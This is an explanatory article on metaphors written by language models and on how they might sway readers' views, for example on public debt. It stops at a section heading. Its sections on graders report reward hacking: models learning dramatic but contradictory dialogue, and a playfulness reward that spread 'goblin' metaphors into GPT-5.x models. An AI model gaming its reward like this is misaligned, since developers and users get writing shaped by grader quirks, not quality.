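# Metaphors written by language models and their influence on readers' judgement

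## What a metaphor does, and why those written by AI raise a question

A metaphor describes one thing as if it were another, so that what people know about the second guides how they think about the first. When journalists say that a government has maxed out its credit card, readers apply what they know about credit cards and think of the government as close to a limit and needing to stop spending. Language models, the AI systems that write the answers in chatbots, also produce metaphors. Finding out whether those metaphors affect what readers conclude means answering some old questions about metaphor and some newer ones about AI.

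The usual vocabulary for describing metaphors comes from the linguist George Lakoff. In *The Contemporary Theory of Metaphor*, Lakoff (1993) says a metaphor links a target domain, the thing the metaphor is about, to a source domain, the thing the speaker compares it to. The mapping is the set of correspondences between the two. His main example is love as a journey. The lovers correspond to travellers, their relationship to the vehicle, their common goals to destinations, and their difficulties to obstacles on the road. People can reason with these correspondences. If one lover says "we're stuck", both know what travellers in a stuck vehicle can do: try to get it moving, sit in it and give up on arriving, or abandon it. Each option has a counterpart in love that nobody has to explain.

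Lakoff warns against mistaking the label "love is a journey" for the metaphor itself, which is the whole set of correspondences (the mapping) between love and journeys. Dozens of phrases, such as "a dead-end street" and "a marriage on the rocks", can therefore belong to one metaphor.

### Simile, literal comparison, analogy and frame

A simile uses "like" or "as". *On Simile* (Israel, Harding and Tobin, 2004) describes the traditional view that a simile makes explicit what a metaphor only implies. Aristotle thought the difference was slight. It may still matter a little to a reader, since "like" signals a comparison.

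A literal comparison differs from a figurative one, even when both use the word "like". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphor* illustrates this with two examples from the philosopher Robert Fogelin. A road grader is like a bulldozer by the ordinary standards for comparing machines, because both push large quantities of dirt around. Margaret Thatcher is like a bulldozer only if the listener changes the standard and looks for more abstract features that a politician could share, such as an ability to wear down large obstacles. Reversing a metaphor can also change its meaning. "Money is blood" means that money gives life by circulating, but "blood is money" means something much grimmer.

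Analogy overlaps with metaphor but has its own role in reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* describes it both as an aid to discovery and as a form of explicit argument. Someone who argues by analogy lists ways in which two things are alike and infers that they are alike in a further way. An opponent can then examine each listed similarity, whereas a metaphor usually leaves the listener to work out what the similarities are.

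A frame is broader than any of these. It is a way of presenting an issue that makes some causes and remedies more prominent than others, and it need not contain a metaphor. A surgeon who quotes a survival rate instead of a death rate, for example, has chosen a frame. *Framing the economy*, by the New Economics Foundation, a think tank critical of austerity, lists several frames in the British Coalition government's case for spending cuts. One of them, "Britain is broke", likens the public finances to a household that has spent all its money. Another, that there is no economic alternative to cuts, needs no metaphor. In metaphorical framing, a metaphor makes some causes and remedies more prominent, as the household comparison does in "Britain is broke".

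### Public debt as a household's debt

The household comparison is a hard case for these distinctions because public debt is real debt. Governments borrow, pay interest and have lenders who worry about repayment, so part of the comparison is literally true. Brookings' *What We Owe* (2016) warns readers not to trust anyone who equates household and government budgets, but grants that the two have basic similarities and works through one. A household earns $60,000 and spends $70,000, so it borrows $10,000 at 5 per cent. The next year it has the same gap plus $500 of interest, so it borrows another $10,500 and owes $20,500 in total. The same arithmetic applies to a finance ministry, and readers can follow it without a metaphor.

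The metaphor begins when speakers treat the state as a family with a credit card, a belt to tighten and a bank manager to face. The political scientists Lucy Barnes and Timothy Hicks asked people about some of the correspondences in a survey, described in the supplementary material (2021) to a paper on this metaphor. They asked whether corporate taxes are like a household's earnings, whether spending on infrastructure is like paying for home improvements, and whether spending on the police is like buying a burglar alarm. The table below gives a shorter mapping, with what it brings in and what it leaves out.

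| | In a household | In a state |
|---|---|---|
| Maps | Wages | Tax revenue |
| Maps | Borrowing when spending exceeds income | Selling bonds when spending exceeds revenue |
| Maps | Repaying the bank with interest | Repaying bondholders with interest |
| Brought in | Prudence: a sensible family lives within its means | A deficit looks careless, whatever it pays for |
| Brought in | Shame at owing money | Debt looks like a moral failing of the government or the nation |
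| Hidden | A family cannot decree itself a rise in pay | A state can raise taxes |
| Hidden | A family cannot print money | Many states issue the currency in which they borrow |
| Hidden | Earners retire and die | A state outlives its lenders and can replace old loans with new ones |

*Making Sense of the National Debt* (2019), from the St. Louis Fed, a regional bank of the US central bank, concentrates on the difference in lifespan between people and governments. Governments last indefinitely, expect to keep collecting taxes, and can borrow again to refinance what they owe. People try to clear their debts before they retire, so they assume that a government must also clear its own at some point. *Deficit Hysteria Redux?* (Nersisyan and Wray, 2010) goes further, arguing that a sovereign state with its own currency cannot become insolvent and that its deficits do not burden future generations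 with debt. Many economists reject parts of that view and object that paying debts with new money causes inflation. Readers can accept the differences in the table without accepting Nersisyan and Wray's view.

The public also disagrees about how far the comparison holds. In March 2019, Barnes and Hicks asked people in Britain how useful ideas about household budgets are for understanding government budgets. Each point on the six-point scale drew between 10 and 21 per cent of those who gave an answer.

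Suppose the source domain is instead a farm, and public debt is the loan a farmer takes out to drain a wet field. The loan still maps to the government's borrowing, but the field maps to roads, schools or power lines, and the harvest to the tax revenue of a richer economy later. If the farmer borrows $10,000 at 5 per cent and the drained field yields $800 more each year, the farmer is $300 a year ahead after interest. The natural question is now whether the crop will cover the interest, rather than how soon the borrowing can stop, as it was for the household, and a farmer who refuses every loan looks timid.

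The farm metaphor also leaves things out. Governments borrow for pensions and salaries as well as for investments like drainage, and some investments, such as a bridge in the wrong place, bring no return. The household metaphor doesn't have to favour thrift either. Barnes and Hicks's survey included mortgages, student loans and business loans as reasons a household might sensibly borrow. A reader who thinks of a mortgage will draw a different conclusion from a reader who thinks of a credit card. The conclusion therefore depends partly on which part of the source domain comes to mind, and the choice of words strongly influences that.

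Politicians use both stories. Juergens and Gechert (2025), in *Passing the Partisan Filter*, took their material from German general election campaigns, in which some politicians argued for reducing the debt and others for public investment. Barnes and Hicks (2022) note in *Are Policy Analogies Persuasive?* that a prominent explanation in political science of why voters accepted austerity is that they understand deficits by analogy with household borrowing.

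### Does metaphor organise thought or decorate it?

That explanation assumes that people think with the metaphor. The best-known defence of this assumption is *Metaphors We Live By* (Lakoff and Johnson, 2003; first published in 1980). Lakoff and Johnson argue that metaphor belongs first to thought and action and second to language, and that most of our ordinary concepts are metaphorical in structure, a view now known as conceptual metaphor theory. Their first example is argument as war. English speakers talk of attacking positions, defending claims and shooting down objections, and in their view these speakers also see the other person as an opponent, plan strategies, and gain or lose ground. Lakoff and Johnson ask the reader to imagine a culture that treats argument as a dance, in which the participants aim at a balanced performance. People there would argue differently, and we might not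 recognise what they were doing as arguing.

The same book argues that a metaphor highlights some aspects of its target and hides others. Someone intent on winning an argument, for example, can forget that the other person is giving up time to try to reach a mutual understanding. Lakoff and Johnson add that the structure a metaphor provides is always partial. We talk of spending and wasting time as we do money, but there are no time banks, and nobody can give us back the time we have spent.

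One objection is that how people talk may not show how they think, and Lakoff and Johnson say themselves that they rely primarily on linguistic evidence. "Attack" may simply have acquired a second meaning, "criticise", which speakers use without thinking of armies. If so, "the nation's credit card" could be a stock phrase for "large deficit" that people hear without changing how they reason about deficits. People can also see where a metaphor fails. Anyone who notices that there are no time banks is thinking about time in some way that does not depend on money.

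Experimental results are mixed. Researchers in Durgin's laboratory at Swarthmore College tested whether reading familiar metaphors makes it easier to understand a new one that draws on the same mapping, as it should if the familiar ones still call up that mapping. They found no such effect in their first experiment, which repeated and extended earlier work by Keysar and colleagues. They did find it in the second, which used better materials, and in the third they found that only metaphors with the matching mapping helped. This is decent evidence that stock phrases can call up a mapping under some conditions. But the experiments tested comprehension, and a reader could understand a metaphor through its mapping without changing an opinion because of it.

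A conventional metaphor is so common that people hardly notice it, while a novel metaphor is one the reader has not met before. Bowdle and Gentner's *The Career of Metaphor* proposes that people process the two differently, and reports three experiments in support. A related paper, *Metaphor Comprehension*, gives the example "science is a glacier". "Glacier" has no established figurative sense, so the reader has to compare science with actual ice and work out what they share (slow, steady progress, perhaps). If enough speakers used "glacier" this way, the word would come to name a general category of slow, steady things, and readers could place science in it without thinking about ice.

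Some metaphors are only partly new. Lakoff discusses a song lyric about driving in the fast lane on the freeway of love. Listeners understand the new phrase at once because it draws on an old mapping of love as a journey. Similarly, a writer can find new wording for public debt every day (a tab at the bar, a loan from the in-laws) while still comparing it to household debt.

### Language models and the argument

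A language model is a system trained to predict text. It writes one word or word piece at a time, choosing each based on all the text before it. Developers first train the model on a very large body of writing, most of it by people, from which it learns the metaphors that people use. They then train it further on examples of good answers and with rewards for answers that raters or automatic graders prefer. This second stage, called post-training, makes the model helpful, orderly, and usually even-tempered on political questions.

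People worried about the influence of metaphors from even-tempered speakers before there were chatbots. In November 2020 the BBC's political editor, Laura Kuenssberg, said of the British government's borrowing that "this is the credit card, the national mortgage, everything absolutely maxed out". A group of economists objected in a letter to the BBC's director general, which the Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank, published as *Economists urge BBC to rethink 'inappropriate' reporting of UK economy* (2020). They argued that a maxed-out card implies a hard limit on borrowing, and that the government was nowhere near one, given that investors were lending to it for thirty years at 0.88 per cent. They added that household analogies carry "an air of objectivity" when respected, neutral commentators use them. Because the remark was public, the economists could quote it, identify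 its claim about borrowing limits and challenge that claim with figures, whereas a chatbot's answer usually reaches one person in private.

The corresponding worry about language models is an argument with four premises.

1. Language models use metaphors when they answer contested questions, although nobody asked for one.
2. The same few metaphors recur across models and across users.
3. A metaphor can shift a reader's judgement.
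4. Readers do not notice the shift, or do not discount it.

Therefore language models may move many people the same way without giving them reasons that anyone can inspect.

All four premises are empirical, and the conclusion needs each of them. If models used only literal language on disputed matters unless someone asked for a comparison, users would have chosen the influence themselves. If one model used household metaphors and another used farm metaphors, readers would be pulled in different directions, and the effects might roughly cancel out across a population. If metaphors were only decoration, repeating the credit card metaphor a billion times would be harmless. And if a reader notices the credit card metaphor and asks whether governments really have borrowing limits, they have turned it back into a claim that evidence can support or refute.

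Researchers can count the metaphors in a model's answers directly, but much of what they know about how metaphors affect readers comes from studies of metaphors that people wrote, such as the experiments that described crime as either a beast or a virus. Anyone who applies those results to a chatbot's answers is assuming that readers treat a metaphor from a machine much as they treat one from a person.

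## How a language model comes to write a metaphor

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a short essay on growing old, and the model has so far written "Time is a". The model assigns a probability to every word or word piece that could come next. The software running it draws one at random, weighted by those probabilities, and adds it to the text. The model then calculates new probabilities for the next one. This procedure can produce either "Time is a thief" or "Time is a dimension", and no step in it labels the first as metaphorical or the second as literal.

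Developers can adjust how the next word is drawn through a setting called the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely words, and a high one spreads it out. In an invented example, the only possible continuations are "thief" at 0.6, "river" at 0.3 and "landlord" at 0.1. The software raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. At temperature 0.5 the power is 2, which gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. These add up to 0.46, so the new probability of "thief" is 0.36 divided by 0.46, or about 0.78. At temperature 2 the software takes square roots instead, which narrows the gaps between the three probabilities.

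| Next word | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| thief | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| river | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| landlord | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

In a thousand essays, "landlord" would appear about 20 times at the low temperature and about 190 times at the high one. "Thief" is the most likely word at every temperature.

Raising the temperature does not reliably produce better metaphors. It makes every unlikely word more likely, and a real model chooses among tens of thousands of word pieces, most of which would make no sense after "Time is a". In *A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity of Large Language Models*, Dinu, Florescu and Resceanu (2025) gave four models a creativity test. They set the temperature to its maximum, along with a related setting that controls how far down the list of likely words the model can draw. Gemini and Falcon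 scored somewhat better than at their default settings, while WizardLM and Llama scored worse.

Metaphors that people find more novel tend to use less probable words. Researchers measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability. With natural logarithms, "thief" has a surprisal of about 0.5 in the example and "landlord" about 2.3. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (Momen, Sitter and colleagues, 2026) compares the surprisal of metaphorical words in three older model families (GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5) with people's ratings of how novel the metaphors were. On a corpus of ordinary English, the correlations were moderate, from about 0.31 to 0.42. The paper also cites an earlier test of the model BERT, which gave novel metaphors low probabilities but did not clearly separate them from nonsense.

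In the same corpus, annotators marked 24,762 of 186,673 words, about 13 per cent, as metaphorical. Other annotators rated the novelty of 15,155 of those, and only 353 passed the threshold for a novel metaphor. Metaphor is therefore common in ordinary English, and nearly all of it is conventional, like "attack" for criticising an argument. A model trained on such text will write metaphors without being asked, and most of them will be conventional too.

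Post-training narrows the choice further. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable, and *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) states its main finding in its title. Suppose post-training raised the probability of "thief" from 0.6 to 0.9 and left 0.08 for "river" and 0.02 for "landlord". Even at temperature 2, the model would then choose "thief" about seven times in ten.

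Because each word depends on the text before it, "thief" makes words such as "steals" and "robs" likelier, and a single source domain can run through a whole paragraph. Making Science Public's *Metaphors AIs live by* collects some extreme cases that users described in March 2026. One user's agents, built on the Chinese model Qwen, would call their home directory a garden and before long announce that they were "practicing being the soil right now". These are anecdotes, but they fit the procedure. (Drawing one word at a time describes only how the text comes out. A model's internal calculations may still prepare for words further ahead.)

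### Systems built to write metaphors

*Making the Familiar Unfamiliar* (Palamas) describes early programs that made metaphors by filling in hand-written templates from databases of word meanings and general knowledge. These programs had limited flexibility. Later systems replaced the verb in a literal sentence, for example turning "the party ended as soon as she left" into "the party died as soon as she left" (Kim, Suh and colleagues, *Metaphorian*, 2023).

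According to Palamas, Chakrabarty and colleagues built MERMAID, published in 2021, by further training an existing language model, BART, on pairs of sentences, one literal and one metaphorical. They added a discriminator, a second component that scores candidate wordings, to get more expressive results. In the same year, Stowe and colleagues added conceptual mappings to guide the output, which gave their system some information about which source domain went with which target domain.

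Metaphorian (2023) helps science writers create extended metaphors, in which many parts of one thing correspond to parts of another. For example, if a cell is a city, the nucleus is the city centre, the mitochondria are the power plants and the Golgi apparatus is the post office. Kim and colleagues built the system on GPT-3, a general-purpose model, without training it further. It used four prompts in sequence. GPT-3 proposed a source domain for the main concept, explained why it fitted, proposed a counterpart for each part of the concept, and explained each choice. The prompts included ten good examples and some rules taken from interviews with writers, such as that all the counterparts must come from the same domain. In a trial with 16 people, users reported more satisfaction, confidence and inspiration, and no loss of control over their writing.

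General-purpose chatbots have since replaced such systems for nearly everyone. A user can get an extended metaphor with a one-sentence request, and chatbots often use metaphors without being asked. Researchers still build dedicated systems, such as METCL, which *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) discusses. Seventy judges, mostly researchers and students, gave METCL's 630 metaphors an average score of 5.99 out of 10. The paper assumes, without measuring it, that the human level is 10 out of 10, but people's metaphors might also average 6.

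### Comparisons with human writers

Kim and colleagues asked six professional science writers to compose extended metaphors for concepts in fields such as astronomy and biology, and then to rate their own group's metaphors and GPT-3's in random order. The writers were willing to use 58 per cent of the human source domains and 23 per cent of GPT-3's. GPT-3's figure rose to 43 per cent with the ten examples and the added rules. The writers also found the human metaphors more original, though not more scientifically precise. They had written the human metaphors, so some may have recognised their own work. GPT-3 is also several generations old.

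Newer comparisons have often used software to score the answers. Dinu and colleagues gave 24 students and 24 models the same eight tasks. Half involved inventing words and half involved figurative language, such as finding a new name for angry small dogs ("fur missiles"). The models averaged 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the students 0.48. An automatic scorer that relies partly on GPT-4 produced these figures, and the students were not native speakers of English, so the 0.04 gap is weak evidence of how the models would compare with experienced writers.

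Palamas compared 1,000 metaphors from GPT-4 with 1,000 human ones on themes such as time, love and fear, without using human raters. The GPT-4 metaphors scored as more novel and less coherent. But the human metaphors were bound to look familiar, because they were existing phrases from literature and everyday idiom, such as "Time is a thief", while GPT-4 was prompted to write in several styles, including fantasy, which produced "Time is a god juggling destinies". The coherence measure is also flawed because it rewards a source and a target that are close in meaning, and a good metaphor often joins things that are far apart.

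The most careful evidence comes from *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025), in which 26 professional writers closely read passages of fiction. Half of the passages came from New Yorker stories, and the open models OLMo and OLMo-2 wrote the other half from summaries of those stories. The writers judged whether each highlighted expression made sense on its own, whether it made sense in context, and whether it was novel. An expression counted as creative only if it met all three conditions.

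The researchers then compared these judgements with a common automatic measure of novelty, which is how rarely a sequence of words occurs in the trillions of words that the models learned from. Rarer sequences were more likely to be judged creative, but even in the rarest quarter, about 91 per cent of judgements were "not creative". Some of the creative expressions used quite ordinary wording, such as a human writer's line "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers." The 91 per cent figure covers human and AI text together, and all kinds of expression as well as metaphors. It is evidence against using rare wording as a test of a good metaphor, whoever wrote it.

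In a small follow-up with stronger models, GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, the odds of an expression counting as creative were about half as high as for human text. Each model wrote only five passages, and the margins of error run from less than a third of the human odds to nearly equal. The human passages came from one of the most selective magazines in the world, so the models were compared with better writing than most people produce.

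### Metaphors that sound apt but do not hold together

A common complaint about AI prose is that its metaphors sound right until the reader thinks about them. Science writers in Kim and colleagues' study gave examples from GPT-3. One mixed two source domains by comparing the sun to a light bulb, the planets to a family and the moon to a sibling. Another compared volcanoes to pieces of a puzzle coming apart, on the ground that volcanoes pull the earth's plates apart. One writer pointed out that this reverses cause and effect, since the plates pull apart first, magma then comes up through the gap, and a volcano may form.

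Saakyan and colleagues found a related pattern in fiction. In text from the two OLMo models, rarer wording was more likely to make no sense in context. Human text showed no such relationship. One of GPT-5's failures was a description of a character praying in "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". These judgements are partly a matter of taste. One rater said an OLMo-2 line mixed metaphors by calling each spoken word a thread in the slow weaving of trust, but threads and weaving belong to the same source domain, and other readers might accept the line.

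One way to check a metaphor is to write out its mapping. In the invented sentence "Public debt is a shadow that lengthens when a nation turns from the sun," the shadow is the debt and the nation casts it. The sun could be thrift, growth, honesty or the next generation, and nothing in the sentence shows which. Shadows also don't lengthen when people turn round. A reader might feel gloomy about debt after reading the sentence, but couldn't infer anything in particular from the comparison. The credit card metaphor, by contrast, implies that there is a limit and that the government is close to it. If metaphors change readers' conclusions by supplying a mapping to reason with, an incoherent metaphor should change them less, although it could still set a mood.

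### Do models grasp the mapping?

A model can write a coherent metaphor without being able to reason from the comparison it makes, because the text it learned from may already contain the whole comparison. For example, many people have written that time is a thief and explained what it steals. Researchers therefore test comprehension separately, usually by asking the model what follows from a metaphor.

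In *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025) gave such a test to seven open models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of Qwen2.5 and two of Gemma 3. In one item, the model reads that a woman's mind is a steel trap and must decide whether it follows that she remembers everything. Across five collections of such pairs, the best model, the larger Qwen2.5, answered about 92 per cent correctly. When they replaced the metaphorical sentences with literal paraphrases, the same model's average fell to about 86 per cent. It should have risen if metaphor were the difficulty.

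They attribute this to the models relying on surface features. In four of the five collections, the people who made the pairs had mostly swapped a few words, so the two sentences in each pair looked very similar. The paraphrases made the sentences longer and less alike. Scores correlated more with word overlap and sentence length than with the presence of metaphor.

This shows that a high score on such a test is weak evidence of understanding, but it doesn't show that the models fail to understand. The one collection of naturally written text had the least similar pairs by the researchers' measure, yet the best model got 90 per cent of it right. The same model got 85 per cent right on another collection with much more similar pairs. Another language model wrote the paraphrases and sometimes changed the meaning, for example by turning a fashion house's "muse" into someone who "worked as a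 model". Some of the fall in scores is therefore due to bad test items.

Pissani, Jobanputra and Demberg (2026), in *LLMs replicate metaphor norms based on word co-occurrence*, asked eight open models to rate 300 two-word metaphors, such as "sharp mind", and compared the results with ratings from 164 native speakers. The models were Apriel 1.5, Mistral Small 3.2, Qwen3-32B, Apertus 70B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-Next, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V3.2. When the metaphors appeared in sentences, the models matched people fairly well on familiarity, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.77. Correlations were lower, between 0.24 and 0.46, for aptness, which is how well the vehicle (the word from the source domain, "sharp" in "sharp mind") conveys important features of the topic (the thing described, "mind"). A model can estimate familiarity from how often words occur together, but to judge aptness it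 has to relate the two words to each other.

People also agree less about aptness than about familiarity, which limits how closely any model could match their average. But based on the study's reliability figures, that limit is roughly 0.85, and the models were well below it.

In a further task, the models had to say which of the two words carries the metaphor, which also requires telling vehicle from topic. Five of the eight reached correlations with human ratings between 0.69 and 0.81, Mistral Small and Apertus were close to zero, and Llama 3.3 was in between. Those last three are conventional chat models, while the other five were trained to work through a problem before answering. This suggests the weakness may shrink as reasoning improves, though eight models are too few to settle it. When the models had to give a category instead of a number, most agreed poorly with people.

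Pissani and colleagues cite evidence more favourable to the models from Ichien and colleagues (2024), who found that human judges preferred GPT-4's interpretations of novel literary metaphors to those of university students. A good interpretation requires something like a mapping, and the model is less likely to be recalling an interpretation when the metaphor is new.

None of these models dates from 2026, and tests of newer ones are scarce. *M3R-Bench* (2026) tests whether models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, can identify a metaphor's target and source domains and explain the connection between them. But its metaphors combine pictures with text, so it is a poor guide to how well a model handles the metaphors in its own written answers. We don't yet know how well the strongest current models understand those.

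### What graders reward

If a language model does the grading in post-training, the model being trained can learn to use the kinds of metaphor that the grader scores highly. Some evidence suggests that such graders give obscure writing higher scores even when it is no better.

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, asked OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 to rate variations on a plain passage about a man walking in the rain who sees a surveillance camera. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) reports that the models, even with their reasoning features on, consistently gave higher marks to versions close to gibberish, with phrases such as "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". Adding nonsense to an argument could also raise or lower their assessment of it. Henry Shevlin of Cambridge University,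 who was not involved, said it wasn't clear to him that humans are so very different.

Saakyan and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they asked leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to pick out the expressions that the professional writers had marked. On a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both misses and false alarms, the models scored above 40 at finding novel expressions but below 20 at finding expressions that made no sense in context. Random guessing scored about 10 and 2, so the models did better than chance at both tasks, but a model used as a grader would notice that a bad metaphor was novel more often than it would notice that the metaphor failed. Smaller models can do worse. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* tested two small models on pairs made up of a story and a shuffled copy of it. Before post-training, one model chose the intact story as the "more creative" 95 per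 cent of the time and the other 88 per cent. After post-training, their answers to that question no longer tracked whether the story made sense.

These preferences can carry over into the writing. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a training run for creative writing in which the developers added a penalty whenever the model found a new way to score well without writing well. One of the earliest penalties, added at step 10, was for dialogue that sounded dramatic and deep but was contradictory or circular. A later one was for sentimental endings that closed on a poetic one-liner.

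### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) describes the best-documented case of a reward changing a model's metaphors. After GPT-5.1 was released in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked for those words to be included in the check. OpenAI found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. A word that appears 2.75 times as often as before can still be rare, and OpenAI did not find the rise especially alarming.

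The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4. In March 2026 the scholar Ted Underwood remarked that ChatGPT creates a "truth-goblin" where a normal person would say there is a catch or a twist. Making Science Public reproduces the conversation, in which another participant suggested that the habit came from the training data, where such words cluster around exceptions and odd cases. That may explain why "goblin" was available as a word for a software fault, but not why its use was rising.

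OpenAI traced the cause to a feature that let users choose ChatGPT's personality. One option, "Nerdy", came with an instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response under Nerdy as elsewhere. OpenAI argued that a general fashion on the internet would have spread the word more evenly.

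The instruction explained only part of this. During training, OpenAI had also used a reward signal to encourage the Nerdy style. Its researchers compared the scores this reward gave to answers to the same problems, some with creature words and some without. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets they audited, the answers that mentioned a goblin or a gremlin scored higher. The reward was meant to encourage playfulness, but it unintentionally favoured creature metaphors because they were an easy way to be playful.

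OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present, but the habit did not stay there. As mentions rose under Nerdy during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the instruction. OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could have spread the habit further. Some of the answers that earned high rewards contained the tic, so the model produced it more often. Developers then reused some of the model's answers as examples in later training, which made the tic more common still. A search of the training examples for GPT-5.5 turned up many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

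OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned the creatures less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI resorted to adding an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice and told the model never to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

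The concentration in one personality, the higher scores and the parallel rise during training are strong evidence that a reward for a general style can produce a specific figurative habit. The evidence about how the habit reached GPT-5.5 is less direct, because OpenAI reports finding the words in the training examples but does not report training the same model without them. The evidence also comes from a company's account of its own product, although users had noticed the goblins independently.

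OpenAI counted words and collected complaints about style but did not test readers' judgement, so the account contains no evidence about whether the metaphors changed what anyone concluded. They might have, because calling a software fault a goblin presents it as a small, hidden creature that makes mischief by itself, and a programmer who thinks of it that way might spend less time asking who wrote the faulty line. People noticed the goblins because the word is so odd in a technical answer. If a reward had favoured household comparisons in answers about public debt, the model would have produced phrases that readers already hear from politicians, and a check for strange verbal tics would probably have missed them.

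## How few metaphors the models use

Someone who asks a chatbot for a metaphor about time and gets a river can't tell that thousands of other users got a river too. Collective diversity is how much the answers from many writers, or from many runs of one model, differ from one another. It can be low even when each answer looks original on its own. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave 102 people and 22 language models standard creativity tests, such as listing unusual uses for a fork. The models matched or beat the people on individual originality, but the models' answers resembled one another much more than the people's did. This remained true when they included only one model from each of seven developers.

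### Measuring the spread of a pool

The usual method uses a separate program, called an embedding model, to turn each text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity score for two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. To score a whole pool, researchers compute the similarity between each text's vector and the average of all the other vectors, then average these scores. A high average means the texts are similar to each other, so the pool has low diversity.

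In an invented example with only two numbers per vector, each text can be drawn as an arrow on a page. Three river metaphors point at 0, 10 and 20 degrees. The angles between each arrow and the centre of the other two are 15, 0 and 15 degrees, and their cosines average 0.98. If the metaphors are instead about a river, a thief and a landlord, and point at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, the angles are 90, 0 and 90 degrees and the average falls to 0.33.

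Another method is to label what each answer compares its topic to, then calculate the effective number of metaphors. This is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of answers that use each metaphor. If half the answers compare the topic to a river and half to a thief, the effective number is 1 / (0.5² + 0.5²), which is 2. If nine in ten use the river and the rest use the thief, it is 1 / (0.9² + 0.1²), or about 1.2, close to the value of 1 for a single metaphor.

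Both methods have weaknesses. Vectors reflect topic, length and style as well as ideas, and a count depends on how the labeller groups metaphors, for example whether he or she treats a tide as a kind of river.

### Time is a river

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They turned the 1,250 answers into vectors, plotted them in two dimensions and saw two clusters. The larger cluster centred on "time is a river" and the smaller on versions of "time is a weaver".

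This was one example from a study of 100 open-ended requests drawn from real chatbot conversations. In 79 per cent of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Two Qwen models, asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

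For comparison, Jiang and colleagues used pairs of answers to different requests, which had similarity scores between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this baseline is far too low, since any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and a format. They measured pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs scored above 0.8. Answering the same request therefore explains some of the similarity in the original study, but not all of it, because the original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often.

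Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model, Claude Fable 5, label what each answer compares time to. It labelled 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 open models, and 750 new answers from 15 mostly newer models. Some columns below add up to more than 100 per cent because some answers contained several metaphors.

| Time is compared to | 43 models from the original study | 15 mostly newer models |
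|---|---|---|
| A river | 90.2% | 80.5% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 4.5% | 16.4% |
| A weaver or tapestry | 3.3% | 13.6% |
| A sculptor | 1.3% | 18.4% |

The weaver cluster mostly disappears, but the river remains. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast between river and weaver may oversimplify. Most of the variety among the newer models came from answers that listed several metaphors for the user to choose from. Of the 617 answers that gave just one, 85 per cent used the river, and the effective number of metaphors was about 1.4.

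Answers about time vary unusually little, however. Schaeffer and colleagues tried twelve topics and labelled the main idea of each answer. The most common idea appeared in 68 per cent of answers about time and 72 per cent of those about change, but in only 23 or 24 per cent of those about nature, food and hope. Asking for originality helped a little. Telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, for instance, cut the most common idea's share from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent of the answers that the labelling model could classify, but did not clearly increase the number of different ideas. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 44 models for an unusual fruit and found similar repetition, with durian making up 44 per cent of the answers.

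Metaphors with the same source domain can also make different points. The labelling model recorded 49 different points that the newer models used the river to make, one being that nobody can keep a moment. Readers who all get the same source domain may still get different mappings, as with the household that can have either a credit card or a mortgage. Counting rivers therefore overstates how similar the inferences that readers might draw from the answers are.

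### One clay pot in seventeen answers

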